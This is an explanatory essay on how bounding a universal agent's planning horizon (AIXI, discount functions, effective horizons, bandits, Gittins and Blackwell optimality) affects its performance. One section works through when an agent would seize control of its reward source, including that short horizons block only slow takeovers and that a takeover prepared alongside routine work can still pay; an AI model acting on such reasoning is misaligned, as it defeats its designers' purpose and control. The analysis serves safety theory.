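# What a Universal Agent Loses When Its Planning Horizon Is Bounded

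## Universal agents, discounting and the effective horizon

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker that starts out ignorant of its surroundings, learns about them by acting, and plans over every environment that a computer program could produce. The standard example is AIXI, designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as an upper limit on what a learning machine could achieve. Its definition does not fix how far into the future rewards count. A short horizon looks attractive for safety, because an agent that gives no weight to distant rewards has no reason to scheme for them. It also seems likely to reduce performance, because many useful tasks pay off late. The size of the loss depends on how "far" is defined and how performance is measured.

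### AIXI and its one free choice

An agent interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Both the action and the environment's response may depend on everything that has happened since the first cycle, so an early action can change the observations and rewards the agent receives a thousand cycles later. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each history to an action.

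An agent that knew its environment could calculate the best policy by working backwards. For every history that could lead up to the last cycle, it would find the action with the highest expected reward. It would then step back one cycle, choose the action that leads to the best average of those results, and repeat until it reached the present. The literature calls this informed agent AIμ. AIXI does not know its environment, so Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, replaced the true probabilities with a mixture. The mixture includes every program that could be the environment and is consistent with the history so far, each weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another thus counts 1,024 times as much, which is a numerical form of Occam's razor. AIXI is the policy with the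 highest expected reward under this mixture.

The universal agent is optimal only on average. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the simplicity weighting, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes two environments and shows that no agent could master both. In one, pressing 1 on the first move brings a reward of 1 forever and pressing 0 brings nothing forever. In the other the effects are swapped, so either choice leaves the agent with no reward in one of the two environments.

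At cycle k, AIXI maximises the expected sum of rewards rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ, so its definition requires a choice of horizon, the last cycle m. In 2000 and again in 2003, Hutter called this choice "the only significant arbitrariness" in the model. The definition also depends on the choice of universal computer and on the sets of possible actions and percepts, but he expected these to matter little. He was unsure about the horizon, which might hardly matter so long as m is very large, or might turn out to be a central topic for the planning side of any AI system.

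Making m infinite does not solve the problem. In an example of Hutter's, an agent earns l days of holiday by working √l consecutive days, and receives a reward of 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of holiday. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. The longer the lifetime, the later the best time to stop working. With an infinite lifetime, it is always better to keep working, so the agent never rests and its total reward is zero. A very large m also makes learning difficult. Hutter's convergence results show that the mixture is a good guide only when the agent's past is much longer than the period it plans over, which is never the case when m is enormous.

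### Discount functions and the effective horizon

The usual way out is to let later rewards count for less. A discount function is a list of weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on, fixed in advance, one for each time step. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, require that no weight be negative, that the weights have a finite total, and that some weight remain at every age. They write Γₜ for the remaining sum, γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …, and define the value of a policy at time t as

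(γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …) / Γₜ.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the value does too. Dividing by Γₜ does not change the ranking of policies, but it keeps values on the same scale over time, even when little discount weight remains.

The effective horizon Hₜ(p) is the smallest h for which the weights from step t to step t+h make up more than a share p of Γₜ. For example, if p is 0.9, more than 90% of the maximum discounted reward still available to the agent falls within this horizon. Since no reward exceeds 1, rewards after Hₜ(p) can change the agent's value by at most 1 − p. Most arguments for and against short horizons rely on this bound.

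Geometric discounting is the commonest kind: each weight is a constant factor γ times the one before. The next n steps then hold a share 1 − γⁿ of the remaining weight, whatever the agent's age. With γ = 0.9, 21 steps hold 89.1% and 22 steps hold 90.2%, so 22 steps are needed. With γ = 0.99 the number is 230. The general formula for a geometric discount, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states, is the logarithm of 1 − p to the base γ, rounded up. (Lattimore and Hutter's definition counts the current step as step zero, so that strictly their H comes out as 21 and 229.)

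With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), by contrast, an agent looks further ahead the older it gets. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the sum from t onwards telescopes to Γₜ = 1/t. The next n steps hold a share n/(t+n) of this sum, so half the weight lies in the next t steps and 90% in the next 9t. Hutter saw some resemblance to people in this, since people at age k seldom plan for much more than the next k years.

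| Weights | Steps holding half the remaining weight | Steps holding 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, factor 0.9, any age | 7 | 22 |
| Geometric, factor 0.99, any age | 69 | 230 |
| 1/(k(k+1)), at age 100 | 100 | 900 |
| 1/(k(k+1)), at age 10,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |

The share p is a convention that differs between papers. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses one half, which gives an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 an effective horizon of about 10 to 20 cycles. On the 90% measure, the same agent's effective horizon is 45 cycles.

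Three other discounting schemes recur. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) writes a fixed lifetime as a weight of 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards, which gives a horizon that shrinks as the end approaches. A moving window counts the next h steps equally and ignores the rest, and the agent replans at every step. Chess programs do something like this. Because the agent may drop a plan it made a moment earlier, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) classes the scheme as time inconsistent. Hutter preferred the universal discount, which gives step k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints k. Its effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

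So the effective horizon can stay constant, shrink, or grow without limit, and the theorems depend a good deal on which it does. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still uses the concept to extend its results from geometric weights to any that decay faster than geometrically. With such weights, the effective horizon never rises above some fixed bound.

### Why anyone would want a short horizon

AIXI's definition does not include the purpose for which the rewards were set up. If the agent can take control of whatever issues them and give itself the maximum from then on, doing so is a policy with a high value. But the takeover takes time, during which the agent gives up reward it could have earned. For example, say the assigned work gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while a takeover gives nothing for 50 steps and then 1 per step for ever. Working is worth 0.5. The takeover is worth the share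 of the discount weight that lies beyond the fiftieth step. For a geometric discount this share is γ⁵⁰, which is 0.005 with a factor of 0.9 and 0.605 with a factor of 0.99, so the first agent keeps working and the second seizes the reward. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows with the agent's age and the share at step t is t/(t+50), so the takeover becomes the better policy once the agent is more than 50 steps old. A longer takeover only delays this change, so under a growing horizon every such plan eventually becomes better than working.

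This is the whole reason for bounding the horizon, but the same arithmetic shows its limits. A takeover that needs only five steps is worth 0.59 even at a discount factor of 0.9, so a short horizon rules out only slow schemes. Geometric weights also never reach zero. If the agent could prepare its 50-step takeover alongside its work, giving up less than about 0.0026 of reward per step, the plan would be worthwhile even at a factor of 0.9. The late gain is worth exactly nothing only under a hard cutoff, past which rewards don't count.

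The calculation also doesn't depend on what the agent does during the 50 steps. A legitimate project that takes as long, earning nothing until it is complete and 1 per step afterwards, gives the same numbers, so an agent that turns down the slow takeover also turns down the project.

### Three yardsticks of capability

How much such an agent has lost depends on the yardstick, and the theorems about universal agents do not all use the same one.

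One way to judge an agent is by its value under its own discount, as defined above. Lattimore and Hutter's optimality results use this measure. Roughly, an agent is asymptotically optimal if, as it ages, its value approaches the best that any policy could achieve under the same discount. A short horizon makes this condition easier to meet because fewer future steps affect the value.

Another measure is the long-run average reward, which ignores the discount and weights every step equally. Hutter proved in 2006 that if the average reward and the discounted value both converge, they converge to the same number, for any summable discount whose weights never increase. The discount may still matter, because the theorem compares two measurements of one stream of rewards and leaves open whether the policy that is best by the discount is also best by the average.

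An agent that acts optimally under its own discount can still earn far less than the best available average reward. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated an approximation of AIμ, which knows its environment, so ignorance could not affect the result. At every step the agent could take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move one step along a path that gave nothing until the sixth step and then gave 1,000. Over 200 cycles, agents with a geometric factor of 0.6 or more stayed on the path and collected 33,000, while agents with a factor of 0.4 or less took the 4 every time and collected 792. At a factor of 0.3, for example, taking the 4 is optimal under the agent's own discount, because the 1,000 is five steps away and so worth only 1,000 × 0.3⁵, or about 2.4. The agent averages about 4 per cycle,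 when 165 is available. Its rewards still satisfy Hutter's theorem, because a constant stream of 4s has both an average and a normalised discounted value of 4.

The remaining measure is whether the agent completes the task its designer wanted done. If the 1,000 stood for a finished six-step job, the agent with the discount factor of 0.3 would never finish one, so it fails on this measure as well as on average reward. Hutter points out that, in general, for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. A horizon of five is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

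Conversely, an agent can achieve the maximum long-run average reward while leaving its designer's task undone. If it takes over its reward source, it collects the maximum reward at every step from then on, so its total reward under its own discount is also close to the maximum.

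## A reward that comes only after a long setup

The slow takeover and the legitimate project in the previous section both gave no reward for 50 steps and then 1 per step. Varying the length of this setup gives a small environment in which one can work out exactly which tasks a given horizon rules out. The agent knows the rules from the start, so only its horizon can make it pass up the better option.

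The agent chooses between two deterministic options. Option A gives a reward of s at every step, where s is between 0 and 1. Option B gives 0 for n steps and 1 at every step after that. B has the higher long-run average reward for every n, because its average tends to 1 while A's stays at s.

### Which agents choose the setup

Under a geometric discount with factor γ, A is worth s and B is worth γⁿ, the share of the weight that lies beyond the first n steps. The agent chooses B when γⁿ > s, or equivalently when n < ln s / ln γ. With s = 0.5, the longest setup it accepts is 6 steps for γ = 0.9, 68 for γ = 0.99 and 692 for γ = 0.999.

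Under a moving window of h steps, A is worth sh in total. B is worth h − n if the setup ends inside the window, and nothing otherwise. So the agent chooses B when n < (1 − s)h. With s = 0.5, it chooses B only if the window is more than twice as long as the setup.

With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), B has value t/(t+n) at step t, so the agent prefers it to choosing A forever when n < t(1 − s)/s. This bound grows with t, so, as with the slow takeover, every setup becomes worth starting once t is large enough.

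The table gives the longest setup, in steps, that each agent accepts.

| Agent | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, factor 0.9 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Geometric, factor 0.99 | 229 | 68 | 22 |
| Geometric, factor 0.999 | 2,301 | 692 | 223 |
| Moving window of 100 steps | 89 | 49 | 19 |
| 1/(k(k+1)), at age 100 | 899 | 99 | 24 |
| 1/(k(k+1)), at age 10,000 | 89,999 | 9,999 | 2,499 |

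Which setups an agent accepts depends on both its horizon and the reward it gives up in the meantime. The 90% effective horizon is the length of the shortest setup that an agent would turn down when the alternative yields a tenth of the maximum reward (s = 0.1).

A designer could therefore make an agent accept a longer setup by reducing s, the reward for routine work, but the effect is small. At a discount factor of 0.99, each tenfold reduction in s lengthens the acceptable setup by only about 229 steps. For the agent to accept a setup of 10,000 steps, s would have to be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

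None of these agents abandons B partway through. After j steps of setup only n − j remain, so B looks better than it did at the start. If the environment lets the agents switch from A to B at any time, they differ in when they start B. Under a geometric discount, waiting one more step earns s now but gives up a reward of 1 that would have come n steps later. That comparison is the same at every age, so the agent starts B immediately or never.

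The agent with weights 1/(k(k+1)) may delay the setup on purpose. Waiting is better than starting until t/(t+n) reaches roughly the square root of s. For s = 0.5, this happens at an age of about 2.4n. In that case, starting a 100-step setup is better than always taking A from step 101 onwards, but the agent does better still by taking A until step 241 and then starting the setup.

### What this means for recognisable tasks

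A step has no fixed duration. An agent with a factor of 0.999 and s = 0.5 accepts setups of up to eleven and a half minutes if a step is a second, or nearly two years if a step is a day. The examples below use days.

A workshop can stop production for 30 days to build a machine that doubles its output. Here s is 0.5, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 builds the machine, while one with a factor of 0.9 doesn't. If the machine raises output only from 0.8 to 1, the longest setup the first agent accepts falls to 22 days, so it no longer builds the machine. An agent with a factor of 0.999 turns down three years (1,095 days) of unpaid training that doubles a worker's pay. Accepting it requires a factor of about 0.9994. For ten years of research that yields nothing until the end, the factor has to exceed 0.9998.

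Research may also fail. Suppose the project succeeds with a known probability q and the agent goes back to earning s if it fails. B is then worth γⁿ(q + (1 − q)s). With s = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the longest project worth doing shrinks from 68 days to 46 when the chance of success is 60%, and to 9 when it is 10%. For an agent that maximizes long-run average reward, the project is worth doing at any chance of success above zero.

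The impatient agent is right if its discount factor γ equals its probability of surviving each cycle. Hutter considered geometric discounting appropriate for such an agent. With a survival probability of 0.99, it has about an even chance of lasting 69 steps, so a longer setup that only doubles its reward is a bad bet. The agent can lose reward when it will in fact keep running and its designer chose γ for another reason, such as keeping the sums finite or discouraging schemes. Hutter had already written in 2000 that exponential discounting "is no real solution" to the choice of horizon, since it introduces an effective horizon of its own.

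### An offer that improves with waiting

With h = 10,000 and s = 0.5, the agent accepts any setup shorter than 5,000 steps, so a long moving window seems to handle long setups as well as a high discount factor does. However, a moving window can also fail for a reason other than being too short.

Suppose the agent can collect one reward, at a step of its choosing. If it collects at step k it receives 1 − 1/(k+1), so the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and approaches 1 the longer the agent waits. It receives nothing at any other step. Hutter used a version of this example in 2006 to show that agents with a moving horizon change their minds, and *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) worked it through for a window of two steps.

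At step 1 the agent can collect 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it waits, planning to collect at step 2. At step 2 its window covers steps 2 and 3, and it can collect 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. This continues forever, and the agent's total reward is zero. A longer window changes only when the agent plans to collect. At step k it plans to collect at step k + h − 1, the last step in its window, and that step becomes one later each time the agent waits.

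Only a one-step window works. An agent with that window ignores the next offer, takes the 1/2 at once, and so does better than an agent that plans a million steps ahead.

An agent that discounts geometrically with a factor γ of 0.9 compares the discounted payments 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, 0.81 × 2/3 = 0.54, 0.729 × 3/4 ≈ 0.547 and 0.656 × 4/5 ≈ 0.525. The third is the largest, so the agent plans to collect at step 3, and it does so when step 3 comes. In general, it collects at the first step k for which k(k+2) exceeds γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.999, it collects about 0.97 at step 31.

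An agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps claims the reward on its last step and gets 1 − 1/(m+1). The agent with weights 1/(k(k+1)) claims the reward immediately if the offer opens at the agent's first step, when its horizon is very short. If the offer opens when the agent is 100 steps old, the agent waits until the offer's seventh step and gets 7/8.

### Discounts that keep to their plans

The windowed agent fails because its later weights conflict with its earlier ones. Lattimore and Hutter model an agent with a separate list of weights for each age k, which sets how much the agent at that age values the reward at each step from k onwards. They call the discounting time-consistent if, in every environment, the policy that is best under one age's list stays best under the lists of later ages. Many people are not consistent in this way. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but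 when the 30 days have passed, they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that discounting is time-consistent exactly when each later list of weights is a rescaled copy of the first, restricted to the steps that remain. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of policies, but any other change can make the agent abandon its plan. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward at step 10 and a larger one at step 11, with the sizes set so that it is indifferent at the start. If the ratio between the two weights has changed by step 10, the agent is no longer indifferent, and a slight change to the rewards produces an environment in which it abandons its plan. A two-step window changes this ratio. The weights on steps 2 and 3 are 1 and 0 at step 1, but 1 and 1 at step 2.

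If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, the theorem shows that only geometric discounting is consistent. The economist Robert Strotz had reached the same result for continuous time in 1955. If the weights depend on the date of the reward, any fixed list of weights is consistent, including 1/(k(k+1)) and the fixed lifetime.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a hard cutoff for safety, because a cutoff that stays two or more steps ahead of the agent can't be time-consistent. A cutoff at a fixed date can be time-consistent, but Lattimore and Hutter point out that someone then has to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

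The loss need not be large, however. Lattimore and Hutter also showed that an agent's loss from changing its mind, measured by its first list of weights, is at most the sum of the differences between the lists it uses. For geometric weights with a hard cutoff h steps ahead, their bound is at most 2γʰ of the total weight, or about 2% for a factor of 0.9 and a cutoff of 44 steps. In the cashing-in example, geometric weights avoid the problem even with a cutoff of two steps. At step 3, an agent with a factor of 0.9 compares 0.75 now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at the next step, and takes the 0.75. The windowed agent fails because it counts every step in its window equally. Declining weights fix this, but an agent with a cutoff at h still gives no value to a setup of h steps or more, so it still fails to start long setups.

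An agent that knows it is inconsistent could instead plan around its future selves. Lattimore and Hutter treat each step's decision as a separate player's move, and look for a policy that no player wants to depart from when its turn comes. With a two-step window there are exactly two such policies, collecting on odd steps and collecting on even steps. If the next player will collect, the present one prefers to wait for the larger reward. If the next player won't, the present one gets no reward within its window unless it collects now. The player at step 1 does better by waiting, so the agent collects 2/3 at step 2. Lattimore and Hutter proved that a policy of this kind always exists under their assumptions, but there may be several, with different rewards and no agreed way to choose between them. They saw this as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

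It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter thought serious inconsistency was rare among them, presumably because few strategic games have rewards like those in the example.

### A high enough factor for any one environment

The setup task seems to be a problem for every fixed discount factor, but a classical result about Markov decision processes favours the agent. In these environments, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In 1962 the mathematician David Blackwell proved that any such process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy, now called Blackwell-optimal, also earns the best possible long-run average reward.

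*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) outlines the proof, which treats the value of each policy as a function of the discount factor γ. It is enough to consider policies that always take the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of these. The value of each one is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such functions either are identical or cross finitely often, so the ranking of policies stops changing once γ passes the last crossing below 1.

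In the setup task, the two choices have equal value only when γⁿ = s, and the agent chooses B whenever the discount factor γ is above s^(1/n). With s = 0.5, a setup of 100 steps needs a discount factor above 0.9931, and a setup of 10,000 steps needs one above 0.99993.

In processes with more crossings, a higher discount factor isn't always an improvement. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives an example with three actions. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately, the second gives 6 after one step and −8 after two, and the third gives 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two. An agent takes the first action if its factor is below 1/4, the second if it is between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again if it is above 1/2, except that the third action ties with the first at exactly 3/4. The paper also shows that two policies can swap places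 at any chosen list of discount factors. An agent needs a factor past all such crossings and ties, where every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. The paper calls this threshold the Blackwell discount factor, and in the example it is 3/4.

Someone who knows the process can bound this threshold without calculating it exactly. Grand-Clément and Petrik gave the first bound that needs no assumption about how the states connect. It depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards, and the common denominator of the rewards and probabilities. The bound is very loose. The setup task with n = 6 and s = 0.5 has seven states and a true threshold of 0.891, but the bound guarantees success only for discount factors within about 10⁻¹³⁸ of 1.

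*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gets much closer by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leaves polynomials with far smaller coefficients. Combining the paper's bound on the coefficients with Cauchy's classical bound on polynomial roots gives a threshold below 0.9965 for the same task. The gap matters because the computation needed to find an optimal policy grows with 1/(1 − γ), and for some methods that must learn the process it grows with the cube of that number.

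Even the true threshold can be very close to 1 in a small process. Allamigeon and colleagues build a chain in which an agent can rest for a reward of 0 or take a reward of −1 to attempt a series of links, each of which holds with a small probability. The agent returns to the start if any link fails, and receives a reward of 1 per step from then on if it completes the chain. With ten links that each hold with probability 0.1, the chain has eleven states and a threshold of about 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. A setup of ten certain steps, with s = 0.5, has a threshold of only 0.933. Research that depends on many independent steps succeeding is more like the chain. Earlier work reviewed by Allamigeon and colleagues found processes in which 1/(1 − γ) has to grow exponentially with the number of states. Even without randomness, it can grow faster than any fixed power of that number.

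### Why no factor is high enough for all of them

Blackwell's theorem covers one finite process at a time, but a universal agent plans over all computable environments. Its class contains the setup task for every n, since each is computable by a short program that needs little more than the digits of n. Each task has a threshold s^(1/n) below 1, but the thresholds approach 1 as n grows. Whatever discount factor γ the designer fixes, the agent therefore refuses the infinitely many setups longer than ln s / ln γ. An agent with a moving window also refuses every setup of (1 − s)h steps or more. Hutter remarked that every effective horizon has a task that needs a longer one, and these bounds give the length of such a task.

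Letting the discount factor tend to 1 doesn't solve this problem. In the cashing-in example, the agent cashes in later as the factor rises, and in the limit it never does. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply because the offer is different at every step, so the process has infinitely many states and no single policy is optimal for all factors near 1. If the offer stopped improving at step 1,000, the process would have finitely many states, and every agent with a high enough factor would cash in then.

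The designer also can't raise a geometric discount factor as the agent gets older. Hutter noted that this can't be done consistently. The theorem on time-consistent discounting requires the weights at each later age to be a rescaled copy of the original list, and raising the factor breaks this. The consistent way to make the agent more patient is to fix one list in advance whose successive weights shrink ever more slowly. In the list 1/(k(k+1)), the weight at step k+1 is k/(k+2) times the weight at step k. This ratio is 0.98 at step 100 and 0.9998 at step 10,000, so the agent behaves locally as if its discount factor were rising towards 1. It eventually passes the threshold for every setup task, but with s = 0.5 it doesn't pass the threshold for a million-step setup until it is about 2.4 million steps old.

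## A bandit in which a fixed-horizon Bayesian agent stops learning

In the setup task, the agent knew the rules and only had to decide whether a delayed reward was worth the wait. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI doesn't know the rules at first, so it also has to decide how much reward to give up in order to learn. Learning reduces its reward now and increases it in later steps, so an agent that gives those steps little weight will give up little reward to learn.

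The standard setting for this choice is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. At each step the agent pulls one of several levers, called arms. Each arm pays out according to a fixed rule, which the agent may not know.

### One pull of an unknown arm

Suppose there are two arms. The agent knows that the first gives a reward of s on every pull. The second always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent assigns probability p to its always giving 1. A single pull of the second arm shows which is true.

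An agent that always pulls the known arm has a value of s. If it tries the unknown arm, it finds a reward of 1 with probability p and stays there, for a value of 1. Otherwise it gets 0 and returns to the known arm at the next step, which under a geometric discount with factor γ is worth γs. Trying the arm is therefore better when p + (1 − p)γs > s, which rearranges to

p > s(1 − γ) / (1 − γs).

The table gives the probability that p has to exceed before the agent tries the arm.

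| Agent | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the current step | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Geometric, factor 0.9 | 1.1% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| Geometric, factor 0.99 | 0.11% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Geometric, factor 0.999 | 0.011% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| 1/(k(k+1)), at age 100 | 0.22% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| 1/(k(k+1)), at age 10,000 | 0.0022% | 0.020% | 0.080% |

A moving window of 100 steps has the same thresholds as a discount factor of 0.99, because in both cases the current step has 1% of the weight.

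When p is below its threshold, a geometric agent never tries the unknown arm. Pulling the known arm teaches it nothing about the other one, so p stays the same, and the comparison is the same at every age. If the unknown arm is good, the agent collects 0.5 per step forever when it could get 1. It expects 0.5 and gets 0.5, so nothing it sees contradicts its beliefs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes this as the general pattern for AIXI, which learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take.

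The agent still acts optimally under its own discount. With p = 0.05, s = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, trying the unknown arm is worth 0.4775 and the known arm is worth 0.5. Under long-run average reward, trying the unknown arm is better, with an expected 0.525 against 0.5. One pull is then worth making for any p above zero, because a single lost reward doesn't affect an infinite average.

As γ tends to 1, the threshold tends to 0. So for every p, the agent will try the arm if γ is high enough, but for any fixed γ below 1, it won't if p is too small. With s = 0.5, the agent tries the arm when 1 − γ is less than the odds that the arm is good. A universal agent gets its odds from program lengths. If the only two candidates were a program for the bad arm and one ten bits longer for the good arm, the odds would be 1 to 1,024 and the agent would need γ above 0.99902. If the good arm's program were twenty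 bits longer instead, 1 − γ would have to be below about one in a million.

With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the agent eventually tries the arm however small p is. Comparing a trial now with a trial one step later gives the same formula, with γ replaced by the ratio of the next weight to the current one, k/(k+2), which tends to 1. With s = 0.5, the agent tries an arm with p = 1% at step 197, and one with p = 0.0001% at about step two million.

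An agent with well-calibrated beliefs loses little on average by ignoring a single unknown arm that is probably worthless. But if there are 100 unknown arms, each independently good with probability 5%, then at least one is good with probability 99.4%, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 still tries none of them. Finding a good one would take 20 pulls on average if the supply of arms never ran out, and at that discount factor the next 20 steps carry 88% of the total weight.

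The loss arises only where the agent has to give up reward to get information. In sequence prediction, the agent sees the correct bit after each guess, whatever it guessed, so a horizon of one step is enough. Leike and Hutter cite this as a task in which AIXI succeeds with a constant horizon of 1.

### Noisy arms and the Gittins index

One pull is seldom enough to learn what a real option is worth. If an arm pays out at random, the agent has to judge after each result whether another pull is worthwhile. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the version with one known arm and geometric discounting to Richard Bellman in 1956. The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that the problem had already taken up much of Allied analysts' energy during the Second World War.

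John Gittins and David Jones solved the discounted multi-armed bandit problem in 1974 by giving each arm a number, now called its Gittins index, that depends only on that arm. The index is the highest discounted average reward the agent can get from the arm by choosing when to stop. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes it as a threshold price, the most worth paying to keep playing. Pulling the arm with the highest index at every step is optimal if the arms are independent and the discount is geometric over an infinite future.

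For the unknown arm above, the best stopping rule is to quit after a 0 and otherwise continue forever. This gives an index of p/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which for p = 0.05 is 0.345 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.840 at 0.99. The arm's expected immediate reward is only 0.05. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, call the difference between the index and the expected immediate reward the learning component. Here it is 0.295 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.790 at 0.99. At 0.9, each of the 100 unknown arms above has an index of 0.345, so the agent prefers the known 0.5 to any of them, and adding more unknown arms would not change this.

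For noisy arms, the state of an arm is the agent's current belief about it. *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains this using coins with an unknown chance of heads, where there are infinitely many possible beliefs and the index is hard to compute. A simpler case can be solved by hand. Suppose the known arm pays 0.5, and the unknown arm pays 1 with probability either 0.75 or 0.25, which the agent initially considers equally likely. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of 0.75 by 3 and each failure divides them by 3, so the agent's belief depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures.

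Suppose an agent that is about to give up on the arm instead plays on until the number of failures minus successes has risen by one, which takes T pulls. It gains 0.25 per pull if the arm is good and loses 0.25 per pull if it is bad. Playing on is better when the odds that the arm is good exceed (1 − B)/(1 − G), where G and B are the expected values of γ^T for a good arm and a bad arm. At γ = 0.9, G is 0.277 and B is 0.830, so the odds must exceed 0.235. The agent therefore plays on at odds of 1 to 3 and gives up at 1 to 9, when it has seen two more failures than successes.

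A bad arm always reaches that point eventually. A good arm can reach it through bad luck, and has a 1/3 chance of ever falling one more failure behind. The agent then goes back to the known arm, which gives it no information about the other, so it never tries the other again.

| Discount factor | Excess of failures at which the agent gives up | Chance that it abandons a good arm forever |
|---|---|---|
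| 0.5 | 1 | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 11.1% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.999 | 6 | 0.14% |

The chance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − γ and is above zero for every factor below 1.

### Settling on the worse arm

Economists call this incomplete learning. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product and chooses from a finite set of prices, each of which is an arm. He showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand, and so may keep charging the wrong price.

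Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, proved a general version for geometric discounting and independent arms, each with finitely many possible payout distributions. At every step, the arm that an optimal strategy selects has a positive probability of remaining an optimal choice forever. While the agent keeps pulling that arm, it learns nothing more about the others, one of which may be better.

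According to Jacko's survey, Brezzi and Lai (2000) generalised Rothschild's result in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, but the result holds only with discounting. Without a discount, many statisticians give priority to complete learning, which requires a strategy to identify the better arm with certainty in the long run. A strategy can do this only by pulling every arm infinitely often. In the approach Gittins founded, the discount factor sets how much learning is worth relative to reward.

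In 1981 the mathematician Frank Kelly showed that, under a technical condition on the agent's initial beliefs, the Gittins rule becomes simple when the discount factor reaches its limit of 1. The agent pulls the arm with the fewest failures so far and breaks ties in favour of the arm with more successes. It learns completely because it keeps returning to every arm, but returning to worse arms lowers its average reward. If two arms pay with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, keeping their failures equal gives the worse arm a quarter of all pulls, so the agent averages 0.625 when 0.75 is available. An agent with a discount factor slightly below 1 nearly always does better.

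To do well in the long run, then, an agent must remain able to learn while the share of pulls it spends on learning falls to zero. A discount whose horizon grows with the agent's age can achieve this. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) notes that the Gittins index theorem is false in general when the discount isn't geometric, so the guarantee for a growing horizon comes from a different argument.

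### Hutter's self-optimising theorem

Hutter gave that argument in 2002 in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. He called a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its value converges to the best possible value in every environment in the class. He proved that if any self-optimising policy exists for a class, then the Bayesian agent that maximises expected discounted reward under a weighted mixture of the class is also self-optimising.

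Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes. A process is ergodic in his sense if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The agent can therefore undo its mistakes, because it can always get back to any state. Bandits are a simple special case. The two environments from the first section aren't ergodic, because the first move decides all later rewards.

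For any finite or countable class of ergodic processes, the Bayesian agent is self-optimising if its discount weights have a finite sum and the ratio γₖ₊₁/γₖ tends to 1. The weights 1/k² and 1/(k(k+1)) meet both conditions, but geometric weights fail the second because their ratio is always γ < 1. When the ratio tends to 1, the share of the remaining weight in the next m steps tends to 0 for any fixed m, so the effective horizon grows without limit. Hutter believed the self-optimising result was new even for bandits.

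The first half of the proof works for any discount. By definition, the Bayesian agent maximizes value averaged over the class, weighted by its current beliefs. If we add up its shortfalls from the optimum in each environment, using the same weights, the total is therefore no larger than any other policy's. This means its shortfall in the true environment is at most the other policy's total divided by the weight the agent gives to the truth. That weight can't sink to zero, because the ratio of the history's probability under the mixture to its probability under the true environment has no tendency to rise and converges to a finite value with probability 1.

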